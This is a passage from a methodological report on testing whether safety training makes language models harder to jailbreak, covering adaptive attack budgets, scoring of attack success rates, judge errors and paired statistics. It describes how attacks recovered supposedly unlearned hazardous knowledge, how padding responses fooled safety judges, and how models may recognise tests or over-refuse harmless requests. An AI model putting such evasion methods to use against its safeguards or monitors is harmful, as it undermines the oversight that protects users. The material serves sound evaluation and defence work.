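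- The training data contained harmful requests with harmful answers, and some of the methods also used refusals. The aim was to stop jailbreaks, so this is a second use of unlearning.
- The title suggests that a model which unlearns theft also forgets how to make bombs. But a random half of a mixed collection probably covers most of the same types of harm as the other half, so the experiment doesn't isolate transfer from one topic to another.
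- The undefended model had received extra training on harmless conversations, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may have weakened its safeguards. This makes it a fair control for the training, but the gain over the model that Meta released could be smaller.
- Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 4.0% to 29.6% with the method described above. With circuit breakers, a related method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful answers, they rose only to 5.2%, so over-refusal can't explain all of the results.

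The attacks included automated searches run on each model, but nobody had redesigned them for unlearning. Against circuit breakers, they succeeded between 0% and 19% of the time on the unseen requests. Nasr and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, as one of 12 defences, and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench using an attacker model that had information about the method and adjusted its attacks after failed attempts. The two studies used different set-ups, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole difference.

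In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, had removed hazardous knowledge at all. For comparison, they also tested DPO training to refuse questions on the same subjects. They measured hazardous knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. They took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, even if the model would normally refuse.

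| Accuracy on hazardous biology | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After the safety method | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After the best attack in the main comparison | 64.7% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

RMU appeared to have removed almost all of the hazardous knowledge, but the attack recovered all of it. The attack recovered only about half of the accuracy lost under NPO, though NPO had also done more damage to general knowledge. In a separate experiment that took more effort, Łucki and colleagues recovered full accuracy from all three models. They used material that contained none of the hazardous knowledge, so the models can't have learned it during the attack. The methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and training a model to refuse has the same weakness.

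The same study describes a language-model counterpart of gradient masking. RMU adds noise to the model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up. Its developers reported that a standard gradient attack failed, but Łucki and colleagues warn that the noise interferes with the attack's search. After they adapted the attack, it raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% by changing only the prompt.

RMU's developers claimed protection only against people without access to the model's internals, and Łucki and colleagues needed that access for all of their attacks. Under Carlini and colleagues' rules, attacks from outside the stated threat model don't refute the original claim, but these attacks do refute the explanation that unlearning stops jailbreaks by removing the knowledge needed to answer. Recovering multiple-choice accuracy is also easier than recovering useful help. When the altered prompts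 restored the model's normal conversational output, its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

More recent results are also mixed. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, tested unlearning defences on a varied collection of jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, the jailbreaks succeeded 16.4% of the time with no defence, between 14.1% and 15.9% with earlier methods, including one from 2025, and 12.2% with their own method, which trains on jailbreaks that evolve along with the model. On the older Llama-2, the earlier methods did considerably better, cutting the rate from 21.2% to between 8.2% and 15.2%, and the new method cut it to 4.4%. Because the new method trains on jailbreaks, it is another second use. Its training requests came from the same set of 50 as the test requests, which may make it look more effective than it is.

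None of these studies tests directly for a by-product gain. A direct test would require a model that has unlearned a single subject, such as hazardous biology, from ordinary documents containing no refusals or jailbreaks. The gain would be a by-product if jailbreaks on an unrelated subject, such as fraud, succeeded less often against this model than against one that had unlearned random text to the same degree.

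### How much effort a by-product claim needs

A full adaptive evaluation is a lot to ask of a team that set out to reduce flattery, so there is a reasonable case for matching the effort to the claim. Carlini and colleagues accept that the reason for the research should shape the test, and that testers should judge a defence by its stated threat model. A team that claims only that copied jailbreaks work less often can test this with copied jailbreaks. Even Nasr and colleagues think filters that fail against adaptive attacks are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. If teams had to choose between the full test and no test, many would run none and miss losses like the one that calmness training caused in Gemma.

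It's also unclear what the full test would be, since a tester can always try another attack. Rando and colleagues point out that attacks on language models have no natural limit comparable to the small changes allowed in attacks on images, because the model should never produce harmful content, whatever the prompt.

Carlini and colleagues think tests with non-adaptive attacks are of very limited use. They reject studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence in any research on robustness. One practical reason is that unskilled attackers can copy skilled ones. A jailbreak called AIM, which Lu and colleagues used to test *Eraser*, had received the most votes in a community that exchanges such prompts. Once someone posts a prompt that defeats a method, others can defeat it by copying that prompt, so even a careful claim about today's copied prompts could be out of date within a week.

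Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate what the tester knows from how long the tester works. Explaining the method to the tester takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it. Only the number of attempts and the hours of work need to depend on the claim. A modest adaptive test may be enough to expose a weak gain. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, successful searches typically needed fewer than 100 attempts, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

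A short adaptive test is therefore a sensible minimum for any claim that a method makes a model harder to jailbreak. A developer who wants to remove another defence because of the improved resistance needs a much longer test, with human testers as well as a search. A team that can run only fixed attacks can still publish its results, as long as it limits the claim to those attacks.

### A stopping rule

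The precise claim about Gemma in the earlier example allowed the attacker 50 attempts per request. This limits attacks on the deployed model but not preparation time, since anyone can download Gemma and practise on it for weeks. The tester therefore needs a separate, larger budget for developing the attack.

Let $S(n)$ be the share of requests that the attack has broken within $n$ attempts each. The doubling check compares $S(2n)$ with $S(n)$ and stops when the difference is zero or close to it. A small team might write down the following rule before it starts:

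1. Set aside 20 harmful requests for developing the attack. Adapt a search to the trained model and another to the matched control, allowing 100 attempts per request, then 200, then 400.
2. Stop when a doubling breaks no new requests on either model and a second search from a fresh start breaks none either. Stop at 400 attempts in any case.
3. Give a person who knows the method one working day on each model, and add any successful ideas to the search.
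4. Run the best attacks on 100 new requests, with 50 attempts per request in total, against three training runs of the method and three of the control.

The searches in the first two steps use at most 32,000 responses, and the final measurement uses at most 30,000. This maximum total is about four times the number of responses needed for the minimum set of fixed attacks described earlier. The actual total should be lower, because the search can skip the remaining attempts on a request once one succeeds.

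The fresh start matters because a search can get stuck. If one search has a 30% chance of breaking a given request, two independent searches have a 51% chance of at least one success, and three have a 66% chance. Nasr and colleagues suspect that running more searches in parallel would help more than running each one longer.

Levelling off can also be misleading. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, their attacker model made almost no progress at first. Partway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the model then improved rapidly until it had an attack that exploited the details of the defence. A tester who stopped during the flat period would have declared the defence secure. The size of the development set also limits what the doubling check can show. If ten requests remain unbroken and a doubling breaks none of them, the true chance of breaking such a request could still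 be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is one reason to include a day of human work even when the search seems to have finished.

If the attack success rate (ASR) is still rising when the search reaches its limit of 400 attempts, the measured ASR is only a lower bound on what an attacker with more attempts could achieve. A low ASR on the trained model is especially hard to interpret if the control's ASR has already levelled off, because the method may only have slowed the attack. The team can allow more attempts on both models or claim only that the attack takes longer.

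## Scoring responses and comparing success rates

After running the attacks, the evaluator has to turn thousands of responses into a success rate, and choices at this stage can decide the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried one jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models and scored the responses twice. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate (ASR) was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge built on ChatGPT, the ranking reversed, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this case and similar ones to argue that ASR comparisons often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

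### What the success rate estimates

If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years, doctors want to know what this implies for other patients. Chouldechova and colleagues think of an ASR in the same way, as an estimate of an unknown quantity that the evaluator has to define. The definition has four parts:

- The *success criterion* says what a response must contain to count as harmful.
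- The *distribution of goals* says which harmful requests the test requests are meant to represent.
- The *attack conditions* cover the attacker's access and resources and the model's settings.
- The *counting rule* says how the results of individual attempts combine into success or failure on a request.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known jailbreak studies compared rates that do not, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

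A different success criterion can change which model looks safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counted any answer that complied with the request as a success, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A model too damaged to write useful instructions could look unsafe under this criterion but safe under Han and colleagues' stricter one, which required specific and convincing answers.

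The requests can also fail to represent the intended goals. Chu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Harmless requests are a particular problem for by-product claims, because a model that refuses more of them will appear more secure when it is only over-refusing.

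Attack conditions include technical details that papers often leave out. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the same gradient attack on the same Llama model with several reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as numerical precision and the format that separates the user's text from the model's. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. A team that tests its trained model with one piece of software and copies the original model's ASR from a paper could easily mistake such a difference for a security gain.

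### One attempt or many

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the gradient attack GCG. But they collected only one response per request for GCG. For their own attack, they collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one.

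Many attempts can make a very weak attack look strong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

or 98%. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things, and the comparison can't show which attack is better.

To find out how much of the result came from the settings, Chouldechova's team repeated the experiment under every setting, generating 49 responses to each of 100 requests. The most important setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The attack success rate rose steadily with temperature when each request got 49 attempts, but with one attempt it stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures.

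The explanation lies in how the success rate varies between requests. If request $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of succeeding on each attempt, the expected ASR with $K$ independent attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1 - (1 - p_i)^K\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of requests. Suppose that 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is 20% with one attempt and still 20% with 49. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the ASR is again 20% with one attempt, but almost 100% with 49.

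A safety method that made a model's responses more uniform could similarly reduce the ASR for persistent attackers without changing the ASR for a single attempt. A method could also lower the single-attempt ASR but raise the ASR for persistent attackers, if the model refused more often on average but occasionally complied with requests that it used to refuse every time. An evaluator who saves several responses to each request can calculate both rates from the same data.

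Repeated plain requests are also a demanding baseline for jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu's team had reported 31% with a single attempt, and 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreaks it tested with about 50 attempts. The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the two teams used different judges. The 83% is also a poor measure of danger, because many of the requests were harmless and 2.0 is an unusually high temperature. Even so, the result suggests that a fair comparison gives plain requests as many attempts as the jailbreaks.

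The number of different attacks matters as much as the number of attempts. Imagine ten jailbreaks, each of which can break a different ten requests out of 100, and works on those half the time:

| Counting rule | Expected ASR |
|---|---|
| One jailbreak, one response | 5% |
| One jailbreak, any of five responses | 10% |
| Any of the ten jailbreaks, one response each | 50% |
| Any of the ten jailbreaks, any of five responses each | 97% |

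A paper could report any of the four numbers as "the attack success rate". Even the name of the rule can be ambiguous, because researchers use "Top-1" both for success with any of several attacks and for the success rate of the best single attack. A team that reports the best single attack should choose it on separate requests, because the attack that scores highest on the test requests will have done so partly by luck.

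### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even if two tests use the same requests and counting rule, with one response per request, the judge's mistakes can produce different success rates for two equally safe models.

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of responses that meet the success criterion. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags as harmful, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. A flagged response is either harmful and correctly flagged, which has probability $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$, or harmless and wrongly flagged, which has probability $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$. The expected ASR is the sum:

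$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one model scores 46% and the other 60%. Those figures imply the following counts for 100 responses from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
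| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of model A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of model B's harmless ones. If A were a model after sycophancy training and B its matched control, the team would report a 14-point security gain that doesn't exist. They would not discover the mistake by checking the judge's overall accuracy, which is 80% on both models.

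An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the equation to estimate the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For model A, this is $(0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16) = 0.5$, and for model B it is $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.5$. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models acting as judges. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, it works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning TPR exceeds FPR. When attacks rarely succeed, the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.

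Even if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. With a judge like the one above, a real drop of 20 points would be measured as a drop of 12.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have an ASR of about 40% with 50 attempts per request. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that people check the flagged responses from attacks that make repeated attempts wherever possible.

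### When training changes the judge's errors

A method that changes how a model writes can change the judge's errors without making the model any safer. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals.

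The judges were less consistent. When the responses were turned into stories, HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, while its false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. Putting these rates into the equation above gives an ASR of 55% for the original responses and 39% for the stories. A safety method that only made a model write its responses as stories would appear to lower the ASR by 16 percentage points.

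Another judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged slightly more of the stories than of the originals, so changing the judge would have reversed the apparent effect. With only 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, a difference this small may be due to chance, but a rise from 12% to 36% is hard to explain that way.

Extra harmless text can have a larger effect. The judge WildGuard was the most accurate on the original responses, at 93%, but it classified every response as safe when Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to the end of each one. They intended this as an attack on the judge, but a model could learn to do something milder from ordinary safety training, such as adding long warnings and advice to everything it writes.

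Judges can also treat models with the same origins differently. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses. The gap between the judges' verdicts varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. They illustrate the variation between models with four versions of Mistral 7B. They also cite a finding that judges wrongly flag more responses from models with circuit breakers, which would make that defence look weaker than it is.

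The attack can also affect scoring errors. Meaningless suffixes sometimes make a model produce confused text, which several common judges mistake for a harmful answer. If sycophancy training made the model less likely to produce such text, the ASR for suffix attacks would fall even if the model had never given a harmful answer.

### An audit of the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well judges perform on responses to attacks. It ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then rated the responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

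The researchers balanced harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, four judges did little better. For plain requests sent repeatedly to Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time, compared with 58% for the same kind of request to the larger Gemma model.

These results do not mean that judges are no better than guessing on jailbreak responses in general, because people rated only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and left many responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged as harmful. Two of the four judges in the audit, the HarmBench judge and Llama Guard 3, were 83% and 92% accurate, respectively, on Eiras and colleagues' original responses, which StrongREJECT had not filtered.

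The audit's totals are inconsistent. Its abstract gives 6,642 labels, but its list of contributions gives 6,442. The first figure is probably right, since it equals the 2,370 labels from the researchers plus the 4,272 from paid labellers. The text also swaps two percentages, reporting 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Average accuracy across all the requests is 57% in one place and 53% in another. None of this changes the conclusion that judges did poorly on these responses, but the swapped percentages affect how often StrongREJECT appears to have been right. If the counts are correct, people considered only about 22% of the flagged responses harmful.

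The proportion of flagged responses that are truly harmful is the judge's *precision*. The researchers multiplied each ASR by the precision to get a corrected rate. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest afterward.

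Multiplying by precision removes false positives but ignores the harmful responses that the judge missed. For model A above, 38 of the 46 flagged responses were harmful, so the correction gives 38%, while the true rate is 50%. The missing 12 points are among the responses that the judge passed as safe. An evaluator can include them by having people label a random sample from each group:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \text{ASR}\cdot h_{\text{flagged}} + (1 - \text{ASR})\cdot h_{\text{unflagged}}$$

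Here $h_{\text{flagged}}$ and $h_{\text{unflagged}}$ are the shares of the flagged and unflagged samples that people consider harmful. For model A, the result is $0.46 \times 0.83 + 0.54 \times 0.22 \approx 0.50$. If few attacks succeed, the unflagged sample has to be fairly large, because even when people find nothing harmful in 50 unflagged responses, the true harmful share could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level.

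Adding more judges cannot replace human labels. In the audit, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, and when all but one misclassified a response, the remaining one usually did too. A second judge is still useful for finding responses that people should review.

### Why each model needs its own labels

Human labels take time, so it is tempting to measure the judge's error rates on the original model and use them to correct the results for the trained one. This can do more harm than leaving the results uncorrected. Applying model A's error rates to model B gives

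$$\frac{0.60 - 0.16}{0.76 - 0.16} \approx 0.73$$

The uncorrected rate was 10 points too high, and the corrected one is 23 points too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, although the judges were marking answers to knowledge questions rather than looking for harmful responses. In one case, applying the same judge error rates to two models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers and moderately useful on Qwen's.

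Fiedler suggests measuring this difference for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. A large gap between the models is a clear warning against sharing labels, but Fiedler acknowledges that a small gap doesn't guarantee sharing is safe. For example, the difference is 0.6 for both model A and model B, yet their error rates can't be swapped, so it is better to compare the TPR and FPR separately.

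Even with the right labels, the Rogan–Gladen formula magnifies any uncertainty when it divides by a small number, as it does with a mediocre judge. Suppose the evaluator has 500 responses from model A and people label 100 of them at random. Estimating the judge's error rates from those labels and applying the formula to the other 400 responses gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Using only the 100 labels gives 5 points, and labelling 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses and weighting them gives about 4. Fiedler's simulations likewise favour PPI++, a method that starts with an estimate from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust it. The Rogan–Gladen formula is useful for understanding how errors distort an ASR, but it is a poor way to estimate one from 100 labels and a mediocre judge.

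### Variation between responses

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measured how much responses to the same prompt vary by collecting ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from 20 open models. A judge scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter the range was at least 0.75. Some of this variation may come from the judge rather than the model. Either way, an evaluator who collects one response per prompt would get noticeably different results from a second run.

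Many studies have the model choose the most probable word at every step, so that it usually gives the same response each time. Beyer and colleagues object that real chatbots don't work this way, and that a model that looks safe under this setting may still produce harmful answers fairly often in normal use.

Collecting more responses to each request helps, but less than adding the same number of new requests. With $m$ responses to each of $n$ requests, the standard error of the one-attempt ASR is

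$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}\right)}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the chance of success differs between requests and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures the randomness of responses to the same request. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 70 never succeed, 20 succeed half the time and 10 always succeed. The ASR is 20%, with a standard error of 4.0 points for one response per request and 3.4 for ten. A thousand different requests of the same kind, with one response each, would reduce it to 1.3. A team that treats ten responses to 100 requests as 1,000 independent results will therefore report far too much precision. Ten paraphrases of the same request cause a similar problem.

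### How many requests to use

Suppose the original model has an ASR of 20% and the trained model 12%, each measured on 100 independent requests. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.052$$

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the 8-point difference, from −2 to 18 points, so the training may have made no difference or slightly increased the ASR. With 400 requests per model, the interval is 3 to 13 points, which excludes zero.

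If the true rates were 20% and 12%, a test with 100 requests per model would give an interval for the difference that excludes zero only about a third of the time. With 400 requests per model, it would do so 87% of the time. Jailbreak datasets typically contain only 100 to 500 requests, according to Beyer and colleagues, and researchers often use a subset. Tests of that size could not confirm or rule out many modest by-products.

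The earlier claim about Gemma required a drop of at least 10 points, so the whole interval has to lie above 10 to support it. If the true ASR fell from 49% to 29%, the team would need about 360 requests per model for an 80% chance of getting such an interval. These calculations leave out judge errors and differences between training runs, which both make the interval wider.

### Comparing models on the same requests

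The team can often use fewer requests by testing both models on the same ones. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and comparing the models request by request removes much of this variation.

Take the 20% and 12% again, but suppose both come from the same 100 requests. Eleven requests succeeded against both models, nine against the original only, one against the trained model only, and 79 against neither. The 90 requests with the same result on both models tell us nothing about which is more secure. Among the other ten, nine favour the trained model. If the training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The standard error is

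$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{9 + 1 - \frac{8^2}{100}} \approx 0.031$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of requests that succeeded against only one model. The interval is now 2 to 14 points, so 100 requests are enough.

Pairing helps more when the models respond similarly. If only four requests had succeeded against both models, 16 against only the original and eight against only the trained model, the ASRs would still be 20% and 12%, but the interval would be about −1 to 17 points, almost as wide as before. Models that differ only in a little fine-tuning will usually respond more similarly than models from different companies, so by-product tests are well suited to paired analysis.

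Pairing also makes repeated responses more useful. In the earlier example with 70, 20 and 10 requests, suppose a second model had the same chance of success as the first on each request. The standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points with one response per request and 1.0 with ten. The differences between requests cancel out, which leaves only the randomness of the responses, and averaging reduces that.

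When an adaptive search produces a different prompt for each model, the evaluator can still pair the results by the underlying request. If there are several responses to each request, the evaluator calculates each model's success rate on that request, takes the difference between the models, and averages the differences across requests.

A *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for the average difference between the two models. A program randomly draws the same number of requests as in the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for each request together. It then recalculates the average difference, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. To account for uncertainty about the judge, the program also redraws the human-labelled responses each time and recalculates the correction, as Fiedler recommends.

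### A scoring protocol

A small team could score its tests as follows:

1. Write down the success criterion, with examples of borderline responses. Fix the requests, model settings, judge and counting rule, and name the main comparison, before looking at any results.
2. Have two people read every request and remove any that a model could answer without causing harm.
3. Send the same requests to every model under the same settings and collect at least five complete responses to each. Save them all, with a record of the attack and the training run, so that others can apply a different counting rule later.
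4. Score every response with the judge, and use a second judge to look for disagreements.
5. For each combination of model and attack, pick 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses at random. If there are fewer than 50 flagged responses, use all of them. Two people label the responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided, and a third settles any disagreement.
6. Calculate the corrected rate from these labels and report it beside the uncorrected one.
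7. For attacks that make many attempts, keep going after the first flagged response, because it may be a false positive. Count the request as broken only when a person has confirmed a harmful response.
8. Compare the models request by request, and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels and the training runs.

Labelling takes the most time. The minimum set described earlier includes six fixed attacks, and testing them on the original model, the matched control and the trained model produces 1,800 responses to label across 18 combinations. At half a minute each, that is 15 hours for each of the two labellers. A team that can't spare the time can start with the attack named in its claim, which needs only 300 labels, and describe its results for the other attacks as uncorrected.

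## Finding out why the gain appears and where it stops

Suppose a team has scored its tests carefully, and the sycophancy-trained model still has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than its matched control. The team can't predict whether the training will help against new attacks until it knows why the training helped against these. If the model has learned to resist pressure, it should also resist untested kinds of pressure. If the training only made the model worse at writing instructions, the gain may disappear when the developer applies the method to a more capable model.

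Weak attacks can produce a false gain, which is why the team adapts its attacks first. Four other explanations need tests of their own:

| Other explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses more of everything | Put harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests rise about as much as refusals of harmful ones |
| The model can no longer give useful harmful help | Separate refusals from failed attempts to help | Failed attempts replace useful answers, while refusals stay level |
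| The model has become more capable in general | Raise capability in another way | The ASR falls by about as much |
| The model recognises the test | Rewrite the same requests to look like ordinary use | The gain shrinks or disappears |

### Refusing more and failing more

Over-refusal is the first thing to check, because it often accompanies a good safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that any particular method causes over-refusal.

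A team can also check whether its scoring rewards indiscriminate caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

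$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

For R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527 and the score is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. The ASR has a similar weakness. The harmonic mean that Irpan and colleagues used avoids it, because a model that answers no harmless requests scores zero.

Loss of ability is harder to spot. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied compressed models, whose weights had been stored less precisely or partly deleted to make the models cheaper to run. They found that the effect of compression on jailbreaks came largely from "attempted but failed" harmful answers. The models still complied with harmful requests, but compression had left them too poor at reasoning to answer well.

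To separate the two effects, an evaluator can split the ASR into two factors:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{useful} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Here an attempt is any response that tries to give the harmful help, and a useful one succeeds. Imagine two methods that both cut the ASR from 50% to 25%, with 100 responses from each model:

| Model | Refused | Tried and failed | Gave useful harmful help |
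|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model C | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Model D | 40 | 35 | 25 |

Model C makes half as many attempts as the original model, and 83% of them are useful, the same share as for the original. Model D makes as many attempts as the original, but only 42% of them are useful. A judge that records only success or failure would give both models the same score.

Agent benchmarks can also hide this difference. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models they compared, 0.89 out of 1, but scored only 30.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to finish them. Low ability doesn't guarantee a high safety score, though, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and scored only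 0.35 for safety.

If failed attempts increase, the team should test the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and format. If the model can no longer write a good recipe for soap, for example, it has probably lost some of its ability as well as its willingness to help with poison. An unlearning method is meant to remove the ability to help with one dangerous subject, so the team should look for losses outside that subject.

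### General capability

A more capable model may interpret a safety rule more accurately or detect a trick that would fool a weaker one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often greater capability might account for progress on safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They took 26 chat models' results on 12 capability tests and put each test on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, and counted correlations below 40% as low.

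The results varied widely between benchmarks. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability, about the same as that between the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, while a sycophancy benchmark had a low correlation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that Ren's team found robustness on jailbreak benchmarks fell as training compute rose.

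More recent results are less clear. Wang and colleagues measured jailbreak resistance with three published templates and found that its correlation with capability was only 0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025. The correlation was 0.34 when they expanded the set to 41 models, but they could not rule out chance as the reason for the change. Correlations from small groups of models are especially unreliable. Two safety scores appeared to trade off among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

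A correlation found on one safety benchmark may not hold on another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that tests with the same label ranked models consistently for capabilities but not for safety. According to the study, this isn't necessarily a design flaw, because a word like "safety" can cover several different properties.

A more basic problem for a team testing one method is that these correlations compare different models. Ren and colleagues report that the Brier score, a measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models. Yet they accept that it may still isolate calibration when someone compares techniques on a single model. Likewise, a jailbreak benchmark could track capability across models even if capability doesn't explain a particular by-product.

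The more direct approach is to measure capability before and after the training. If capability hasn't changed, it is unlikely to explain the security gain. If it has risen, the team can compare the model with one whose capability rose by a similar amount through ordinary training in, say, mathematics. A security gain that comes from capability is still real, but the developer might have got it from the next routine upgrade without any sycophancy training.

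### Recognising the test

Benchmark requests often look unlike what ordinary users write. They tend to be short and blunt, and some jailbreak templates have been public for years. A method might make a model more cautious with such text without changing how it responds to a real attacker.

To test whether the gain depends on how the benchmark's requests look, the team can rewrite each harmful request with the background, spelling mistakes and practical details of a real conversation. Two people should check that the new version still asks for the same harmful help. The team should also run both versions on the original model, because the rewriting may make a request easier or harder to refuse. If the ASR falls by 15 points on the original requests but only 3 on the rewritten ones, most of the gain depends on how the benchmark looks.

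When a model writes out its reasoning, a remark about being tested is a useful warning. The absence of such remarks proves little, since a model may respond to familiar wording without mentioning it.

### Testing the mechanism

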